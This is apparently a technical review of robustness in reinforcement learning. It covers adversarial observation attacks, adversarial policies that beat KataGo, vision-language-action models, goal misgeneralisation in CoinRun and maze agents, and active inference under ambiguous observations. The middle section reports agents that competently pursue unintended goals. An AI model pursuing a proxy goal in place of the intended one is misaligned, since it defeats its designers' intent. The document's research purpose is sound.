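An agent that tosses a coin earns 50 from every state, whatever the adversary does, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it observes. An agent that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. No policy can match that in states 2 and 3 and also earn something from state 1, because the adversary would exploit any chance that the agent moves. A designer can choose between the two policies by assigning a probability to each starting state. If all three are equally likely, always staying averages 67 and tossing a coin averages 50.

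For practical use, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. At each state, the training program searches B(s) for the false observation that changes the action most, and penalises the size of that change. One of their tests used the Atari game Pong, where an ordinary agent won every game 21–0. When an attacker could alter each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255, the same agent lost every game 21–0. The agent trained with the penalty still won 21–0 under attack, and they could prove that no permitted alteration would have changed any of its actions. In Road Runner, a busier game, they could prove this for 47.5% of the actions.

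The more obvious remedy, training the agent on attacked observations, worked badly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an ordinary agent scored 3,168 without an attack. Agents trained with an attack on half of their steps scored 174, and those trained with an attack on every step scored 6.

### Learning to attack and learning to resist

The attacks in those early experiments followed hand-designed rules. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built on a lemma from the 2020 paper, which states that if the policy stays fixed, finding the most damaging adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the false observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm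 can train the adversary without access to the agent's network, because the agent is part of the adversary's environment.

The first test used a small grid with a target and several traps, and an agent whose policy was calculated exactly instead of approximated with a neural network. An adversary that could misreport the agent's position by one cell sent the agent into a trap again and again. Erratic neural network responses are therefore not the only source of the weakness, and smoothing the network cannot remove it entirely.

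If the adversary is fixed instead, its false observations follow a fixed rule. The agent's problem is then a POMDP, so memory can help. A reported position may look plausible by itself but be impossible given where the agent was a moment ago and which way it moved. On the grid, a POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that scored almost perfectly against the same adversary.

That policy counters one adversary, and a new one might beat it. The 2021 method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), therefore repeatedly updates the agent and then the adversary, keeping one fixed while the other trains. For memory, the agent uses an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

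The tests used four simulated robots. In the table, the first number is the average return without an attack, and the second is the return under the strongest of six kinds of attack. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and "penalty" is the 2020 penalty on changes of action. The team trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
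|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| PPO with penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
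| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The negative scores mean the adversary made the robot move away from its goal. Memory did little by itself, and on HalfCheetah the ordinary agent with memory did worse under attack than the one without. Combined with ATLA, memory improved the result on all four robots, perhaps because an agent must see false observations in training to learn to use its memory against them.

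These results are from 2021 and probably overstated the agents' robustness even then, because a score under attack reflects only the attacks that were tried. The penalty-trained Ant agent scored 3,412 under the strongest of the older attacks, but 2,511 once Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary against it. Xu and colleagues describe a later attack, PA-AD, that first finds the most damaging change in the agent's behaviour and then searches for a false observation that produces it. Splitting the search this way makes it manageable when observations are large.

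### Opponents that never touch the sensors

Attackers can rarely edit another agent's sensor data. A pedestrian, for example, can't edit a car's camera images but can walk into view. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) tested whether such ordinary actions are enough to defeat a policy.

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86% of the games by falling over and lying on the ground in a contorted position, without ever learning to block. A normal blocker won 47%.

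A further test showed that the runner lost because of the blocker's posture in its observations. Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's position in its input with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the fallen blocker. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the original losses, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shoot-out, however, random and limp opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so unfamiliarity explains some of the losses in that game.

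In this experiment, the runner's sensors report the blocker's position correctly, and the fault lies in how the policy responds to it. A controller that checks for broken sensors would therefore not detect the problem. Masking resembles setting a sensor's precision to zero, which let the robot arm recover, but against a normal blocker it cut the runner's win rate from 53% to 22%.

Training the runner further against the fallen blocker protected it from that blocker, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that worked. Unlike the first, the new blocker physically got in the runner's way, which may mean that few easier attacks were left.

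### KataGo

Those runners were not very good at their game, and better players might be harder to fool. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, was a good test of this. Go players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The whole board is visible and the rules are known exactly, so sensor noise or a wrong model of the game can't explain KataGo's mistakes.

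Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo hardly searched ahead, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. This works because KataGo misjudges the danger to such groups.

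KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then won only 118 of 2,000 games against a version with minimal search, and none of 400 when that version searched more. But the adversary was winning again after some further training.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each version.

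| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
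| Nine rounds | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so none of these versions was weak. The defences made attacks harder, and the drop from 81% to 4% shows that more search can defeat some attacks. But training the separate adversary used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. KataGo learned to handle only the rings it had met, although the various rings look much alike to a human and a novice can learn to handle them all.

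The nine rounds also exposed a problem with alternating training. Three of the intermediate versions of KataGo seemed unusually robust, but Tseng and colleagues think the adversaries trained against them had got stuck. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, describes the same problem. If the attacker's reward is only the victim's loss, training can produce a weak attacker and a victim that resists only that attacker. The paper's remedy is to reward the attacker separately for making the robot fail.

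Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so training on enough different attacks might work. The main difficulty is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence over the nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that needs less computing power. It looks for situations that a given policy handles badly, and it doesn't require training an attacker. But finding weaknesses faster won't be enough if each repair remains as narrow as KataGo's.

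### Robots that follow written instructions

More recent robots often use vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are pre-trained on images, text and robot demonstrations, and engineers increasingly finish their training with reinforcement learning. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding success alone can leave such a model dependent on the exact conditions in which it was trained.

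The method adds two penalties. One limits how sharply the probability of an action changes when the observation changes, much like the 2020 penalty. The other limits how far the model's average action can shift from one training update to the next. A proof again uses these quantities to bound the loss of return, but the bound is loose because it contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step of the task can magnify an error by 10%, the factor passes 13,000 after 100 steps.

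The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Some tests shifted, rotated, recoloured or partly covered the camera images, and others added random noise to the arm's movements. The joint test combined rotated images with mild movement noise. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | Altered images | Noisy movements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (imitation of demonstrations) | 80.6% | 53.5% | 69.5% |
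| RIPT-VLA (reinforcement learning for success only) | 80.8% | 50.5% | 78.2% |
| RobustVLA | 82.5% | 54.8% | 78.7% |
| RobustVLA with gradually increasing noise | 82.2% | 54.7% | 82.1% |

Reinforcement learning for success alone made almost no difference with altered images and did slightly worse with noisy movements. Its advantage in the joint test came almost entirely from the longest tasks, where success rose from 40.8% to 72.2%. Some of that gain may reflect greater skill at long tasks rather than resistance to disturbance. The penalties helped only slightly. When the images were shifted sideways, RobustVLA succeeded 42.1% of the time, less than the 46.4% of GEVRM, an older imitation-trained model.

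All of these disturbances were random or fixed in advance, and nobody trained an adversary against the finished models. The 82% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform against one.

### Are worst-case attackers realistic?

Tests with a learned adversary may greatly exaggerate the danger, because sensor noise isn't designed to mislead the policy. The 2021 experiments partly support this objection. Random noise of the same maximum size reduced the ordinary PPO agents' return by between 7% and 34%, while the learned adversary reduced it by at least 76%. The adversary could also train indefinitely against a fixed policy, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

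Gleave and colleagues reply that a frozen victim is realistic, because engineers normally validate a safety-critical system and then stop changing it. Their fallen blocker and the Go adversaries also show that an attacker doesn't need access to the sensors. A human expert has reproduced several of the Go attacks without a computer's help. The original Go adversary also won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer, which it hadn't been trained against.

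For Zhang and colleagues, the adversary can represent the worst measurement error within known limits, not only a person. This matters if a single error could wreck a car. Many real faults also fall somewhere between random noise and an attack. A frozen encoder gives a wrong reading at every step, and the errors don't average out, but no one chose them to cause harm.

Whether protection is worthwhile also depends on how much it lowers the return when there is no attack. On Hopper and Walker2d, the penalised agents scored at least as well as the ordinary ones without an attack. On HalfCheetah the penalty halved the normal return, so it improves the average return only if the robot is under attack in at least about 49% of its runs. ATLA with memory and the penalty lowers that threshold to about 15%. That is still a lot of attacks for most robots, but the calculation counts only average return,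 and an engineer who has to prevent even one serious accident would accept a larger loss of return.

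## What does a trained policy follow when cues that agreed in training come apart?

A policy can also fail when its observations are accurate and nobody is attacking it. Two features of the environment, such as a coin and the wall behind it, may always appear together in training. If they later appear separately, the policy has to follow one or the other, and its training may not have determined which.

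### Why training can't settle it

Suppose every training level of a video game has a coin beside the right-hand wall, and reaching the coin earns a reward of 10. A policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the wall make the same moves and earn the same reward. More levels of the same kind won't distinguish them, and neither will a better reward function, since the reward was already correct. Which policy the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network and training algorithm to learn.

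*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity when two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but require different behaviour elsewhere. If we know only that a training method produces a capable agent that does well in training, we cannot rule out that the agent will pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. The proof does not show how likely this is.

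Training on a few levels where the cues conflict may not be enough to make a policy follow the right one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider returns between 0 and 1 and a training method that stops when the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If the cues conflict in a share α of the levels, a policy that always follows the wrong cue loses at most α on average. With α at 1%, it loses at most 0.01, so a method with ε of 0.01 or more could accept it. Testing on similar levels would not reveal the problem, because the policy would score at least 99% of the maximum there too.

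### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels per game, then tested them on levels where the cues no longer agreed.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that the training levels needn't cover every position, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere.

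In the first maze task, the agent was a mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. A larger region helped, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

The second maze task had no such location cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

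The last task rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key it could find, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, and occasionally got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

Langosco and colleagues didn't mix levels where the cues agree with levels where they separate in the keys task, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues later did so in a similar one. Ordinary training worked only when about 10% of levels separated the cues. The same was true in a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, but 1% was enough in another maze where the cheese was usually on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe general rule.

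Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that select levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's actual return. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods train it on such levels more often. In the corner maze, all of the methods worked with a 1% share of such levels. The strongest method, which could also edit levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

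Few real tasks allow that exact calculation. When the same method estimated the best return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys task, where an agent rarely gets a high return by chance if there are few chests. If no training level separated the cues, the method could succeed only if its edits created levels that did.

### Did the agent have a goal?

Langosco and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence because the agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

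To make the distinction precise, they compare whether an agent's path is better explained by trying to reach some goal or by following fixed responses to whatever was in front of it. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation if the goal explains the path better but the reward is low. On a small grid, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a mostly random path. However, they had scripted these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

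A more basic objection is that several goals can explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to head for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept moving right in all 114 cases. But the critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward to guide training, gave its highest value just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

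The yellow gem is a better example of how behaviour can mislead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the game's images for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents.

A screen makes yellow by combining red and green. An agent that has learned to find a yellow line through the green channel will have trouble seeing a red line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it may choose the gem even if it doesn't favour colour over shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. They conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour came from an arbitrary choice of channel. Changing only the random seed could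 change an agent's preference, so testing one trained agent is a poor guide to what another will prefer.

They also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of runs already indicates a full preference for it.

### Crossing the cues and looking inside

Testing every combination of cues can help narrow down the explanations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, and sometimes trained them again on a second object. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects made from four colours and six shapes, with 100 episodes per pair.

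The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

They explain this persistence with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed level, and features the network learns faster receive more of the increase. Suppose the level is 10 and shape gains four times as much as colour. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 8 and "red" is worth 2. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the cross already provides 8, so the value rises by only 2, of which "black" gets 0.4. Offered a red ring and a black ring, the agent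 should be about five times as likely to choose the red one, although its latest training was on black.

Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that left out the order of the stages predicted them nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so the results for individual agents are less reliable than the overall patterns.

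Researchers can also examine the network itself. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies parts of a network that track the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in those parts with activity from mazes where the cheese was in the bottom right, the policy in most cases headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training. This suggests that a network can represent both the cheese and the corner, so it may be too simple to say that the policy only seeks the corner.

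A simpler policy can make such experiments unnecessary. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees that a person can read. Before the test, the tree for a small grid task with lava showed that the policy hadn't learned to look for the goal. The agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it therefore lost its competence too.

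### Rewriting experience so that the cues separate

If the environment never separates two cues, a designer can try to separate them in the recorded data. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe a car trained in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness doesn't cause traffic, but human activity links the two. The car may learn to rely on this link and then fail on a busy night. Training with small errors in every observation doesn't help much, because a small error never turns an empty road into a crowded one.

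Their method picks one variable in a recorded state, such as the amount of traffic, then searches other records for a state that differs greatly in that variable but is otherwise similar, and copies that state's value into the original. A learned model predicts the next state and reward. The model includes a graph of which inputs affect which outputs, and training penalizes the number of links, so the model tends to drop unneeded inputs. The agent trains on a mixture of real and rewritten experience.

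Ding and colleagues tested the method on four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. The table's scores are scaled so that SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gets 1 under training conditions. ATLA, described in the previous section, trains against a learned adversary.

| Task | SAC, cues separated | ATLA, cues separated | Causal method, cues separated | Causal method, training conditions |
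|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

When the cues no longer agreed, the causal method averaged 0.91, compared with 0.40 for SAC and 0.39 for ATLA. ATLA's robustness to false observations did not carry over to misleading correlations. The causal method lost little performance under training conditions, although performance fell everywhere if it rewrote more than about 80% of the data.

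The method could change one cue without touching the others because these tasks gave the agent a short list of variables, whereas a CoinRun agent receives only pixels. Swapping values can also break a real causal link, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes lowers performance. The method may not generalise well to other kinds of change either. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented 17 robust methods, including this one, in *RobustRLlib* and found that the change a method targets doesn't reliably predict where it does well.

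More fundamentally, rewriting can't supply missing evidence about the reward. If the coin was always beside the wall, the records contain no case where the agent reached the wall and the coin wasn't there. The penalty on links favors a model that predicts the reward from one cue, but that cue might be the wall instead of the coin.

### Asking for help

An agent could instead detect an unusual situation and ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun with an agent trained only with coins at the end of the level. When it asked for help, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the next action.

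The first agent asked the mentor for help when the uncertainty in its action probabilities exceeded a threshold. It collected more coins than an agent that never asked, but it made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the mentor stepped in earlier. Asking when a separate detector flagged unusual observations did only as well as random asking, even at its best.

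To see what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules for asking, this time on the test levels. The rule that received the game image triggered requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received only the first agent's internal features triggered requests in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and seemed to respond to ledges rather than to the coin.

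Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. That would explain why the agent wasn't uncertain when it passed one, because a policy that never learned to distinguish the coin from the wall can't detect a conflict between them. But the evidence that the coin isn't represented at all is weak. In the original experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents collected the misplaced coin somewhat more often than they would have if it had been invisible.

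The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that its agent learns to pursue the coin when it continues learning on levels with misplaced coins, without receiving reward information there. Such levels can reveal that there are two possible goals but not which one the designer meant, so the method needs some other reason to favour the coin.

### What would an active inference agent do?

None of the experiments above used an active inference agent, so what follows is a prediction from the theory. The designer would specify in the agent's model that it prefers to collect the coin. If the model also treated the coin's position as separate from the wall's, the agent should go to a coin in the middle of the level, because plans that reach the coin would have a lower expected free energy. A reinforcement learning planner with the same model and an explicit reward for the coin should do the same. The advantage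 would come from planning with an explicit goal, which the CoinRun policy never had.

The agent could still fail if it had learned where coins usually are. Suppose that it has seen 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end, and started with no opinion about how often this happens. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the next coin is elsewhere are 1 to 100,001. It now sees a coin in the middle, through a detector that is right 99.9% of the time:

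$$\frac{1}{100{,}001}\times\frac{0.999}{0.001}\approx 0.01$$

The agent would assign a probability of about 99% to a detector error and would continue to the wall. A second, independent detection would raise the probability of a coin in the middle to 91%. But successive images of the same object are rarely independent, so a detector that was wrong once might well be wrong again.

The designer also has to connect the word "coin" to the pixels on the screen. If the agent learns that connection only from levels where the coin is beside the wall, its coin detector may respond to the wall. The agent would then go to the wrong place even though its preference is correct.

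## How do agents act when an observation fits several states of the world?

Suppose the office robot leaves a lift and sees a corner that looks the same on the fourth and seventh floors. Its camera works and nobody is deceiving it, but it can't tell from the picture which floor it is on. It can drive on until it finds a floor number on a wall, remember which button it pressed in the lift, or guess.

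Guessing is sensible if a mistake would set an agent back less than gathering better information would, and unavoidable if there is no better information. How the agent guesses still matters. Suppose a robot is at a corner that looks the same on the fourth and seventh floors, and it doesn't know which floor it is on. Its charger is to the left on the fourth floor and to the right on the seventh, and a wrong turn leads back to the corner. A robot without memory that always turns left will never find the charger on the seventh floor. If it instead picks left or right with equal probability at every visit, it needs two attempts on average on either floor. A robot that remembers its last turn can try the other direction next, so it needs at most two attempts.

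### What another look is worth

A reward maximiser values a look only for the better choice that it may allow. Suppose that an agent with belief b can look once, at cost c, before it chooses an action a with reward R_a. If b′ is its belief after the look, the look is worth

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{b'}[R_a]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_b[R_a]}_{\text{gain from a better choice}}\;-\;c\;+\;w\,I(b)$$

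Here I(b) is the expected information gain and w is the weight the agent gives it. A reward maximiser has w = 0, and an agent that minimises expected free energy has w = 1.

In a simple example, an agent must name which of two equally likely states it is in, and it receives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It can look first, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward and indicates the correct state 75% of the time. A guess earns 0 on average and a choice after one look earns 0.5 before the subtraction, so looking raises the reward maximiser's expected reward by 0.4. The active inference agent also counts the expected information gain of 0.13 nats, which raises the value of looking to 0.53, so both agents look. If the reward were the same whichever state the agent named, looking would have a value of −0.1 for the reward maximiser and +0.03 for the active inference agent. Only the active inference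 agent would then look, even though the information could not increase its reward.

Cooper and Velasquez proved an equivalence that extends this comparison to any number of looks, with I(b) added to the reward for each one. The proof covers finite games in which looking does not change the hidden state and later rewards are not discounted. A second proof allows for movement between looks. Together, the proofs apply to inspecting a bridge with a scanner, but not to drilling that damages the material being sampled or to observing a target that moves away.

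This weight depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward and penalty by ten doesn't change how a reward maximiser acts, but it makes the information bonus ten times smaller relative to reward. Cooper and Velasquez argue that engineers don't need to tune the weight because the theory sets it to 1, but this is true only after a designer has decided that one point of reward is worth one nat.

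The bonus can raise average reward only for a planner with a short horizon, because a planner that looks far enough ahead already earns the highest possible average by definition.

### Where the bonus helps

The experiments used short horizons. In Diagnosis, the agent must identify one of four conditions using two tests, each of which is 80% accurate and reduces the reward by 1. A correct diagnosis adds 10 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 50. In Bandit, one of four arms gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1, and the agent can inspect an arm for a penalty of 0.5. In Tileworld, a target is hidden in a grid, and the agent can choose among several scans that indicate which part of the grid contains it, each with 80% accuracy. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and the mean reward. The last column shows results with an added information bonus, whose weight of 100 Cooper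 and Velasquez found by a search on each task.

| Task | Looks planned ahead | Reward only | Expected free energy | Bonus weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3 | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 | 99.3%, −3.63 |
| Bandit | 2 | 69.6%, +5.65 | 87.3%, +6.27 | 99.8%, +3.78 |
| Tileworld, 6 × 6 | 2 | 73.7%, −21.47 | 72.8%, −21.13 | 98.4%, −24.31 |

On Diagnosis, the three agents in the table seem to have differed in when they stopped testing, not in which tests they chose. This is a simpler explanation than that of Cooper and Velasquez, who attribute the advantage of expected free energy mainly to its choice of tests. An agent that repeats each test until one answer leads the other by two would be right 88.6% of the time after 5.9 tests on average. A required lead of three gives 96.9% after 9.7 tests, and a lead of four gives 99.2% after 13.2. The three agents ran 5.91, 9.73 and 13.21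 tests.

The short horizon also affects whether the agent keeps testing. With a lead of two on both tests, a reward planner that looks three tests ahead values further testing at 0.035 less than an immediate diagnosis. The information bonus adds about 0.09 to the value of testing, which is enough to make the agent continue. A planner that looked five tests ahead would continue without any bonus. With a horizon of only two tests, the bonus is too small to change the decision, and the two agents tied at about 89% in Cooper and Velasquez's runs at that depth.

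The largest gap appeared on an 8 × 8 Tileworld, where the reward planner succeeded 2.5% of the time and the expected free energy agent 66.5%. Two scans raise the expected payoff of a guess by 1.46 but carry a penalty of 2, so a planner that looks only two scans ahead guesses without scanning, even though four scans would raise the payoff by 5.2 for a penalty of 4.

By the same arithmetic, the expected free energy agent should also have guessed immediately. Two scans provide 0.39 nats of information, which raises their value to only 1.85. In bits, the information is 0.56 and the total just exceeds 2. This suggests that the program measured information in bits, which is equivalent to multiplying the information in nats by 1.44. Cooper and Velasquez say that the choice of unit makes almost no difference, but here it seems to determine whether the agent scans at all.

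In RockSample, a more elaborate test, a rover drives around a grid and decides which rocks to collect. A good rock earns 10 and a bad one loses 10. The rover can check rocks from a distance, but less reliably the further away they are. With eight rocks on a 7 × 7 grid, expected free energy scored 19.57, reward planning scored 11.75, and a bonus weight of 5 scored 20.82. With eleven rocks on an 11 × 11 grid, expected free energy and reward planning both scored 13.64, apparently because looking two steps ahead was not enough for either.

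### Where it makes no difference

The two planners tied on Tiger, where the agent can observe only by listening. The bonus lowered the reward in the two-state game with payoffs of +1 and −1. There, the expected free energy agent was right more often than the reward planner (97.1% against 90.5%), but it took 5.55 looks instead of 3.22. Each look reduces the reward, so it ended with 0.39 instead of 0.49.

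In the navigation task, the agent searches for a hidden goal and receives a warm or cold signal after every move. It has no separate action for observing. An agent that moved towards the most probable cell did best on every grid, reaching the goal in 91.1% of games on a 3 × 3 grid and 68.0% on a 7 × 7 grid. The expected free energy agent reached it in 86.5% and 61.6%. Its detours used up moves and brought little information that it wouldn't have received anyway.

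Heavier discounting also removed the advantage. At a discount factor of 0.99, expected free energy led reward planning by 7 percentage points on Diagnosis and 22 on Bandit. At 0.95 it led by 1 point on Diagnosis but trailed by 3 on Bandit, and at 0.90 it trailed by 1.6 and 4.8. Each agent played only 500 games at each setting, so the small deficits may be due to chance. Cooper and Velasquez attribute the lost advantage to heavy discounting, which gives both agents such a short effective horizon that neither gathers enough evidence.

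They also generated 100 two-state games at random and searched for the best weight in each. With a weight of 1, the agent's reward was within 5% or half a point of the best in 9% of the games when it planned one step ahead, and in 32% when it planned three. Tuning the weight would therefore have helped in most of these games. All of these agents had exact figures for their sensors' accuracy, which real agents rarely have.

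### Finding the way in a maze

Two smaller tests put active inference agents in places that look alike. *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues, 2024) simulated a maze from experiments on rats. Its three corridors have identical ends, and the agent gets rewards by visiting them in the order left, centre, right, centre. The centre always comes next after a side corridor, but after the centre the agent has to know which side it came from to choose the next corridor.

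To make the task harder, Van de Maele and colleagues erased the agent's beliefs with probability one third whenever it entered a corridor, so it had to work out again where it was and which stage of the sequence it had reached. One agent minimised expected free energy, and another used only the part that scores rewards. The full agent chose the correct corridor significantly more often (p = 0.0147), apparently because it went to recognisable places such as the junction to find its position. It took 23.48 steps between rewards and the reward-only agent took 26.3, but this difference was not significant. Without the erasures, the reward-only agent did well enough.

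The evidence is thin. The paper reports 300 trials in the text but 20 trials of 300 steps in a caption. Both agents also scored spatial plans of only five moves, so this may be another case where a bonus makes up for a short planning horizon.

The other test, from *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, is a fog-walls maze in which the agent has eight moves to reach a goal. The direct route takes four moves, but it crosses a cell where the agent often drifts sideways and then a patch of fog, where an observation fits any of five cells equally well. The other route runs along the top row and takes all eight moves, but the agent always knows its position.

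With a correct model, the full expected free energy planner took the top row and reached the goal in all 30 runs. Two planners without the terms for ambiguity and information entered the fog and reached the goal in 18 and 17 runs. With eleven moves instead of eight, an agent that got lost had time to recover, and the better of these two planners reached the goal in 29 of 30 runs.

However, the planners that entered the fog planned as if they would always know where they had landed, which an ordinary reward maximiser for a POMDP doesn't do. A reward maximiser that planned over its future beliefs would have foreseen getting lost, and it should also have taken the top row, since that route always succeeds. The test therefore shows that an agent should consider what it will be able to see, but not that it needs a separate reward for information.

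The results changed when the agent had to learn what each cell looks like. At first the full planner entered the fog, because every cell was equally new to it. After about 30 episodes it had learned that the fog was uninformative, and from then on it always reached the goal. A version that kept the penalty for ambiguity but had no reward for learning never reached the goal in 500 episodes. It treated every unvisited cell as maximally ambiguous, so it stayed at the start and bumped into a wall.

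### Memory instead of beliefs

A reinforcement learning agent usually deals with look-alike states by means of a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, which updates its internal state with each new observation:

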